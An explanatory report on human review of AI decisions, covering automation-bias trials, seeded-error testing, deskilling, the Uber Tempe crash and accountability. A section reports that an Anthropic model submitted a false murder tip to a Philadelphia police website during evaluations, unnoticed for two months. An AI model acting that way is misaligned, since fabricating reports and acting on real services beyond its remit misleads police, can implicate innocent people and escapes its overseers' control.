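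UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This reply describes who formally decides but does not address the concern about the target, because a medical director can sign every refusal and still follow the algorithm almost every time.

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge had to assume at that stage that the families' allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced doctors' judgement. Walter's success in her separate case does not establish what UnitedHealth did.

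### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed such actions in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers unintended actions Claude took on real websites. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

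The police could not easily tell that an AI model had made up the tip. Anthropic's staff could find out what the model had done only by examining the record of its actions. If nobody had to approve the submission, the only human review available was a check of that record afterwards, which is a detective control. If the police had taken the tip seriously, two months would have been long enough to waste a lot of work or bring suspicion on an innocent person.

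The two months include both the time to find the tip and the time to tell the police, so the figure doesn't show how long the tip went unnoticed. Faster review would only help find the tip sooner. How soon the police hear about it after that depends on who has the duty to tell them.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a model being evaluated cannot send a tip to the police even if no one is monitoring it.

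### Why incidents give no failure rate

Failures of human review attract far more attention than successes. The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver at the wheel led to a federal investigation, but a safety driver who brakes in time seldom makes the news. When a lawyer deletes an AI-invented case before filing a brief, no court rules on the error, and the lawyer may not keep any record of it.

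Suppose two companies each have five public incidents in a year. Reviewers caught 5 of 10 AI errors at one company and 495 of 500 at the other. The public record is the same for both, even though their catch rates are 50% and 99%.

With *p* as the AI's error rate and *h* as the reviewers' catch rate, as before, the expected number of recorded incidents is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *h*) × *d*,

where *N* is the number of AI outputs that people review and *d* is the share of missed errors that someone later discovers and records. An incident database supplies only the final product. Charlotin's quarterly count fell by about 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If everything else stayed the same, a 19% fall in the AI's error rate would explain it, as Charlotin suggests. So would a rise in the catch rate from 60% to about 67%, or judges writing about 19% fewer of the invented citations that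 got through.

Appeals against insurers' decisions present the same difficulty. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals, at least 180 reversals, and 99,800 refusals that were never appealed. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, in which case a smaller share of the other refusals would be wrong. But some patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal, or may have died first. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%.

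## Trials of training and of better review procedures

Incidents show how review can fail, but not how to improve it. Researchers can test possible improvements by giving similar groups of reviewers the same AI errors and varying only the training or the procedure. Most improvements they have found are modest. Explanations of the AI's answers, a popular remedy, can make reviewers more willing to accept a wrong answer.

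### What a course can teach

A course for reviewers can cover how AI works, how it fails in their task, and how to check its output. Someone who reviews claims like Laura's might learn that a language model produces likely text, that the weather agent tends to confuse neighbouring suburbs, or that the quickest way to check a storm is to open the weather bureau's map. The legal duties to train staff mostly let the employer decide which of these to teach.

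Lessons on how AI works can raise people's AI literacy scores. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who practised by playing the role of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They did not score significantly higher on recognising persuasion by an AI, and the literacy scale doesn't measure whether someone can catch a wrong answer.

A little knowledge of AI may even make over-reliance worse. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies. In one of them, by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 people classified aircraft with an AI's advice. Those who knew very little about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable had the best balance between the two. A short course might therefore turn a sceptical beginner into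 an over-confident user, but the study can't confirm this because it compared people who already differed in what they knew.

Teaching people how AI fails at a particular task looks more promising. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones. It also describes Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel's comparison of five short lessons, in which the most effective one pointed out typical faults in generated images. But such training often makes people more suspicious of real images too.

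A more suspicious reviewer also rejects more correct answers. Suppose a course raises a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 80% and the false-rejection rate from 5% to 7%, and the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer catches four more errors but wrongly rejects about 20 more correct answers. The course would still look successful in a trial that tested the reviewer only on wrong outputs.

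Knowledge of the subject also helps. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with an AI's help. Those trained in wound care were less likely to accept its false recommendations. In another study, 40 university students evaluated loans, and they relied less on wrong predictions if the researchers had given them some knowledge of lending. An employer with a limited training budget might gain more from a course on the subject under review than from one on AI.

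Few studies have tested training in how to check AI output. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, while stressing their personal responsibility had no significant effect. This finding does not support the expectation in some organisations that having to sign off on a decision will make a reviewer careful.

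### Trained physicians and wrong advice

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical sources, but did not have to.

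Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other half. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 20). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the group given some wrong advice.

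These averages include three cases where both groups saw the same correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three would be about 28 points. So the errors did considerable harm even though the physicians had studied how to evaluate AI output and were free to ignore it.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the harm, but it can't show whether the course reduced it, because every physician had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have fallen from 85% to 60%, in which case the course prevented about half of the harm, or they might have scored the same 73%. Measuring the effect of the course would take four groups, with and without training and with and without errors.

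In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information might have had the same effect. A colleague's mistaken note could also have misled the physicians, but the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall was due to deference to a machine.

The Greek marking experiment by Goulas and colleagues supports this objection to some extent, because teachers stayed close to a wrong mark whether it came from an AI or a colleague. A physician who accepts wrong advice can harm the patient whatever its source, but the reason for accepting it affects which remedy to choose. Lessons about AI address the cause if people trust machines in particular too much, but if any proposed answer sways them, they may need a different procedure instead.

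### A warning light from three other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a different procedure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 physicians. The entry criteria on DecenTrialz, a clinical trial listing website, required at least 10 hours of training on language models. The physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

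The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families, so that it did not depend on ChatGPT's own estimate of its accuracy.

The physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be barely noticeable or quite large. Because the same group saw both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, the trial cannot separate their effects. The score is also an average over all six cases, so it could have risen because physicians rejected more wrong advice or because they made better use of correct advice.

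The two trials don't establish that the extra information recovers about half of the 14 points lost to wrong advice. The second trial used different physicians and a newer model, and it had no group with error-free advice, so the number of points its control group had lost is unknown.

This procedure moves part of the checking to the three models, which assess the recommendation, while the physician decides how to respond to the light. Suppose physicians reject 70% of wrong recommendations under a red light but only 20% under a green one. If the models give a red light to 80% of the wrong recommendations, physicians catch 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of them. If the models give a red light to only half, physicians catch 45%, even though they are just as careful.

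Errors that researchers create by altering a correct recommendation may also be unusually easy for other models to spot, because those models can often work out the right answer and disagree. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, perhaps because a case is misleading, the other models may well make the same one. A green light would then falsely reassure the physician, much like the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study. A trial that used the model's own errors would show how much of the gain remains in ordinary work.

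### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives some early examples: checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and the requirement to consider an alternative. With AI, the usual method is to delay the machine's answer or to make people commit to their own answer before they see it.

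In the best-known test, described by Romeo and Conti, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some people had to request the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to decide before seeing it and could then change their minds. When the AI was wrong, these three groups followed it less often than people who simply saw its suggestion with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was right, the two approaches worked about equally well.

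Participants preferred the simpler systems and trusted them more, even though they caught fewer errors when using them. An organisation that chooses its review screen by staff preference could therefore pick the less effective design. The forcing procedures helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. Judging first did not help the doctors in Schlicker's study either.

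Asking people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer can also have mixed effects. In another study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, Cabitza and colleagues had 12 radiologists interpret scans and 44 cardiologists interpret heart tracings. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but wrong advice influenced them more. Those who judged first sometimes clung to their own opinion, and some trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

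Judging first is therefore easiest to justify when a missed error would do serious harm and the reviewer is good at the task unaided. It also takes time. Cao and colleagues found that people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look before the AI's suggestion appeared, and that the suggestion influenced them more when they had to decide quickly afterwards. If an employer introduces a judge-first rule but keeps the same daily quota, reviewers have to rush at least one of the two judgements. One option is to apply the rule only to the most serious cases and allow extra time for those.

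### Explanations that take less effort to check

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They did not combine the results into one estimate. The tasks ranged from reading mammograms to solving mazes, so their conclusion doesn't rule out that a good explanation could help with a specific task.

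Several of the studies suggest how explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. In one, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage radiologists to diagnose disease that wasn't there. The radiologists may have concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Other researchers found that complicated explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones misled psychiatrists choosing antidepressants.

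A written argument seems particularly likely to persuade. In the tutoring experiment, Chen and colleagues sometimes added the AI's reasons in text and sometimes highlighted the relevant words in the tutor's message. The highlighting, which only directs attention, had no notable effect, but the written reasons significantly increased over-reliance when the AI was wrong. A fluent argument can give the reader a reason to accept a wrong answer.

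In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze unaided. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but it is easy to follow a line the AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall.

Designers can use the same test to decide what to put on a review screen. A map showing the storm's path and Laura's address would pass, but a paragraph explaining the weather agent's confidence would not.

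### Warnings about error

A warning is cheaper than a course and takes only seconds to read. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the study with dark and light cells. In each of its three experiments, the AI was wrong about one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 60 samples in the first phase. In the second phase, participants worked without the AI.

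In the first experiment, the difference between the wordings "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The clearest result was that the "20% wrong" group did better than people given no figure, but only in the second half of the first phase.

The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong, with figures for the second experiment averaged over its two versions:

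| | Warned | Not warned | Never had AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, with AI advice | 17% | 30% | – |
| Second experiment, after AI advice stopped | 14% | 28% | – |
| Third experiment, with AI advice | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Third experiment, after AI advice stopped | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The warning appeared to work in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People who had read the warning still misclassified these samples about eight times as often as people who had no AI.

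Vicente and Matute argue that the warning had a lasting benefit in the third experiment, because only the unwarned group's later error rate was significantly above that of people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

Knowing how often an AI errs also does not tell people which answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the group given no figure later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer than any other group to the true 17%, yet followed its mistakes most often. A warning might work better if it named the type of sample to look at twice. A general warning is easy to give, and in the first experiment it did not make people worse at the other samples, but it is a poor substitute for a procedure that finds the errors.

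### What phishing training suggests

Security researchers have tested training on a much larger scale. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password, and many employers send harmless imitations to train their staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of sending ten imitation emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023.

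The hospital group randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees in the training groups who clicked a link saw a page about phishing. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1% or 2% of recipients fell for some emails and about 30% fell for others. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before.

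One likely reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but did not complete it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who completed a static page showed no such improvement.

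The content of the training may matter less than the reminder. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. But *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which teaching people mindfulness techniques protected them better than teaching them more rules. Ten days later, fewer people in the mindfulness group fell for an email asking for their university password.

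Reviewing AI output differs from reading hospital email in several ways. A nurse reads email between other tasks, but checking is the reviewer's job, so an employer can set aside time for training and require reviewers to finish it. The hospital trained only people who had just clicked, typically about 10% of recipients, while a course for reviewers can reach all of them. Attackers also design emails to deceive and change their methods when people catch on. An AI that confuses two suburbs may keep doing so until it is updated, so a lesson about that mistake could stay useful for longer. The trial also counted clicks on fake phishing emails, which would not show whether training made staff ignore genuine messages.

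Trials of training for AI review also need a control group. If an employer tests reviewers with difficult errors in January, trains them, and then tests them with easy errors in June, the catch rate will rise even if they have learned nothing. Attendance records don't show that training worked either, since people can complete a course and perform exactly as before.

### Planting errors, from airports to AI review

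Seeded errors can measure a reviewer's catch rate during ordinary work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the method at airport checkpoints.

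The airport version is called threat image projection. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun or another forbidden item into the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener, who doesn't know the item was added, either raises the alarm or lets the bag through. The system records the decision and immediately tells the screener it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would almost never get otherwise, because real threats are so rare.

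An organisation could do the same with AI outputs in the following steps:

1. Staff collect mistakes that the AI has really made, and note how common and how harmful each kind is.
2. They put the same kinds of mistake into otherwise normal outputs and record the correct answers.
3. Software adds these outputs to the reviewers' queue at random times, with nothing to distinguish them from real work.
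4. If a reviewer approves one, the software stops it before anyone acts on it.
5. The reviewer learns straight away whether they caught the error, and what it was.
6. Staff calculate the catch rate for each kind of error, and check a sample of genuine outputs for false rejections.
7. They replace the planted errors regularly, and whenever an update changes how the AI fails.

For Project Nemo, a planted error could be an invented claim from a suburb that the storm missed. Step 4 would prevent a payment to a customer who doesn't exist. If the test altered a real claim, such as Laura's, the software would have to restore the correct version, and she might wait longer for her money.

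Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. If the true rate were 45%, they would catch 30 or more in only about one test in 40, and if it were 74%, they would catch 30 or fewer about as rarely. The organisation can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of such errors, but it cannot tell whether they catch more than half. With 120 catches out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

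Fifty errors are far too few to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each receive five errors and one catches three, that reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Airports have the same difficulty judging screeners. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find.

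Comparing results before and after a course also requires many planted errors. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 before the course and 36 of 50 after it, their catch rate would have risen from 60% to 72%. But the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −6 to +30 points, so the course might have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12-point improvement from 60%, the organisation would need about 240 planted errors in each period.

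The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted errors were easy to spot and reviewers caught 23 of them, but only seven of the 25 hard ones. The overall catch rate is 60%, but if four out of five of the AI's real errors are hard, reviewers would catch only about 41% of the real errors. Airports have struggled with this problem too, because software that places items at random produces images that vary widely in difficulty, and some don't look realistic.

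Planted errors make reviewers more alert, which is a problem mainly in a short test. If the organisation plants errors permanently, the higher error rate becomes part of normal work, and the added alertness is a benefit. The drawback is the time reviewers spend on invented cases.

Regular results could settle questions that organisations now guess at. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over that period. An organisation whose staff review AI output could compare the share of errors they catch early and late in a shift before deciding how long shifts should be.

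### Losing the skill to check

Even a good procedure may become less effective if reviewers lose the skills it depends on, as both Bainbridge and Mitchell et al. warned. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the same warning but does not measure the loss directly. A 2025 colonoscopy study came closer to doing so.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to find polyps, growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI, both in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

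Before the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, it matters for review because doctors who rely on the AI to mark polyps have to notice the ones the AI misses.

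Critics replied that the study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods were different, and the workload grew from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The detection rate in the examinations with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. That is consistent with a change in the patients or the working conditions, but doesn't prove it.

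Even a real loss of skill might not affect every part of review. A doctor who finds fewer polyps unaided might still be good at dismissing the AI's false alarms, because that only requires looking closely at the spot the AI has marked.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This is a sensible precaution, and the results would show whether people's own judgement was getting worse. But the Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Either the fall in detection had another cause, or that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

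## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

Checking a decision, being accountable for its outcome and being legally liable for it are separate responsibilities, and they often fall on different people. Suppose Sofia, a self-employed plumber, asks a European bank for 15,000 euros to buy a van. The bank's software, which another company built, mistakes one month of her income for her annual income and recommends refusal. A loan officer has her bank statements on file but, with a target of 80 applications an hour, has only 45 seconds to review hers, and clicks "refuse".

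| Who | Part in the refusal | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (reviewer) | Approved the recommendation | Doing the check |
| Lending manager | Chose the software and set the hourly target | Owning the outcome |
| Bank (deployer) | Refused the loan in its own name | Usually liable to Sofia, if anyone is |
| Software company (provider) | Built the tool that misread her income | Liable to the bank under their contract, and sometimes to Sofia |

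Owning the outcome means having to explain the refusal, correct it and prevent similar errors. Liability means a court or regulator can punish someone or order them to pay. The manager can own an outcome for which nobody is liable. Lenders may lawfully refuse loans for many reasons, so Sofia may have no claim for damages, but she still needs someone to reread her statements.

The bank cannot simply send her to the software company. Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* says a supplier contract gives the deployer a way to recover its losses but no defence against a claim by the person harmed. Even that recovery depends on the contract's wording. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 says vendors may use the contract to protect themselves from liability. Sanders, who is not a lawyer, expects liability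 to fall mostly on the company using the AI, and on an individual employee only for gross negligence.

If the provider itself calculates a credit score and the bank draws strongly on it, the provider has its own duties to Sofia under the SCHUFA ruling.

When many people contribute to a decision, each can blame someone or something else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands" in 1996. A loan officer can blame the target they had to meet, the manager can blame the software, and the software company can blame the officer who was supposed to check it.

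### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person closest to an accident often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. The operator takes the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

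Elish's argument about misplaced blame depends on how much control the person really had. An operator may formally be in charge while the designers have decided what the screen shows, when the machine hands over control and how many seconds the operator then has to respond. The operator is also the easiest person to find, because investigators can see who was at the controls but may need months to trace a design decision made years earlier.

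JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, applies the idea to negligence law, using the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 as an example. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, but the pilots had come to rely on it and did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disconnected, they were too disengaged to recover from the dive. JOLT Digest argues that the law cannot require people to step in at the moment a system fails, because long passive supervision has left them least able to react then.

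Part of this argument would excuse people who are at fault. Pilots, loan officers and safety drivers accept a job that consists of monitoring, and some neglect it in ways that the system's design did not cause. Deciding whether someone is a crumple zone therefore requires examining closely what they could have done.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if it failed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how the operator, the software and the company may have contributed to the crash.

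Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the entire trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down toward it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

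The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in order to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After the delay the car still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if braking could prevent a crash, not merely make it less severe.

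Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

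NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, criticises the agency for blaming Vasquez after describing so many failures by the company. But the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019)). The agency does not assign legal fault. It addressed its six recommendations to Uber,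 the federal road safety regulator, Arizona and an association of state vehicle authorities, and none to operators.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

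Elish's argument fits the prosecution well but Vasquez's conduct less well, because she was far from powerless. She had a clear view of the road, working brakes and three weeks of training that covered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber's rules forbade her to use a phone. But Uber had assigned her alone to watch a system that seldom failed, on a loop she had already completed 73 times with the software driving, and it rarely checked whether she was watching. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. Vasquez could deserve blame for watching television, but Uber deserved more blame than it got.

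Uber's later changes, most of which it could have made before the crash, support that view. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted the operators and reported to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

### When accountability makes people check

Many reviewers might check less if they never had to answer for anything. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by having students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers led some students to expect that they would have to justify their performance to someone else. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions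 showed less automation bias, a result that RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) points out to today's AI users. Students accountable for other parts of the task, such as their speed, did not show this benefit.

The same researchers had less success with professionals. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their errors, but the pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This could mean that accountability reduces errors when people actually feel accountable. It could also mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case an employer could not produce the same result by announcing a new policy.

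Later tests are small and have mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer et al. (2023), stressing people's personal responsibility had no significant effect. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy. Accountability made people share more, which shows that it can change how they work with an AI but not that it helps them catch its errors.

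A comparison of participants in earlier studies provides indirect support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. But experts also know more about the task, so the comparison doesn't show whether they were less biased because they cared about the answer or because they could recognise a wrong one.

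What people are accountable for seems to matter more than how strongly they are made to feel accountable. Sofia's loan officer is already accountable for getting through 80 files an hour, which makes careful checking less likely. If the officer expected to explain a random sample of decisions each month, including why the bank statements did or did not support the software's figure, they would have a reason to open the statements.

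In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise the same concern, that managers who use algorithms can make worse decisions when they anticipate what someone else prefers. A loan officer whose boss has championed the software may find it safest to agree with its recommendations. naviHealth's reported target of keeping to the algorithm's predictions would likewise make employees accountable to an audience whose preference they already know.

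The students who did better in the experiments expected to have to explain themselves whatever happened, while someone in a moral crumple zone takes the blame after an accident. Uber treated phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators breaking the rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But by its own account, it usually looked at the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation, so an operator who had never been reported had little reason to expect anyone to ask what she had been looking at.

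### How organisations assign responsibility

The oldest method is professional sign-off. Lawyers sign briefs, doctors sign treatment plans and engineers sign drawings, and they can lose their licences over what they sign. This works best when the person signing has the expertise and time to check all of the work. Sign-off makes clear who is responsible, but it places that responsibility on the person closest to the error, who may have had no say in choosing the AI. The risk of losing their licences also did not stop the lawyers who filed invented citations.

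British financial regulation places responsibility on senior managers. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to record which of them is responsible for each part of the business. If something goes wrong there, regulators can act against that manager personally if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised its main technology supplier. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that a vendor's assurances about its software are not enough to clear a manager of responsibility.

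Unlike a loan officer, a senior manager can change the budget, the software and the hourly target. But a manager responsible for all of a bank's technology will never see Sofia's file and relies on reports from staff, which may show only that officers approve 97% of recommendations.

A third approach is to name a business owner for each use of AI, such as the lending manager for the income reader. Pluralsight's *AI accountability*, a page by a training company, recommends naming a specific person, not just a team, for every agent. It warns against leaving ownership with the engineers who built the agent, since the business process, the data and the agent's permissions may all change within six months. The owner can notice these changes only if someone keeps the record of ownership up to date.

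Naming an owner also does not give that person control. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of respondents said that other parts of the business were deploying technology faster than IT staff could track it. These figures are self-reported, and executives have an interest in saying that their responsibilities exceed their powers. Still, executives as well as reviewers can evidently become crumple zones.

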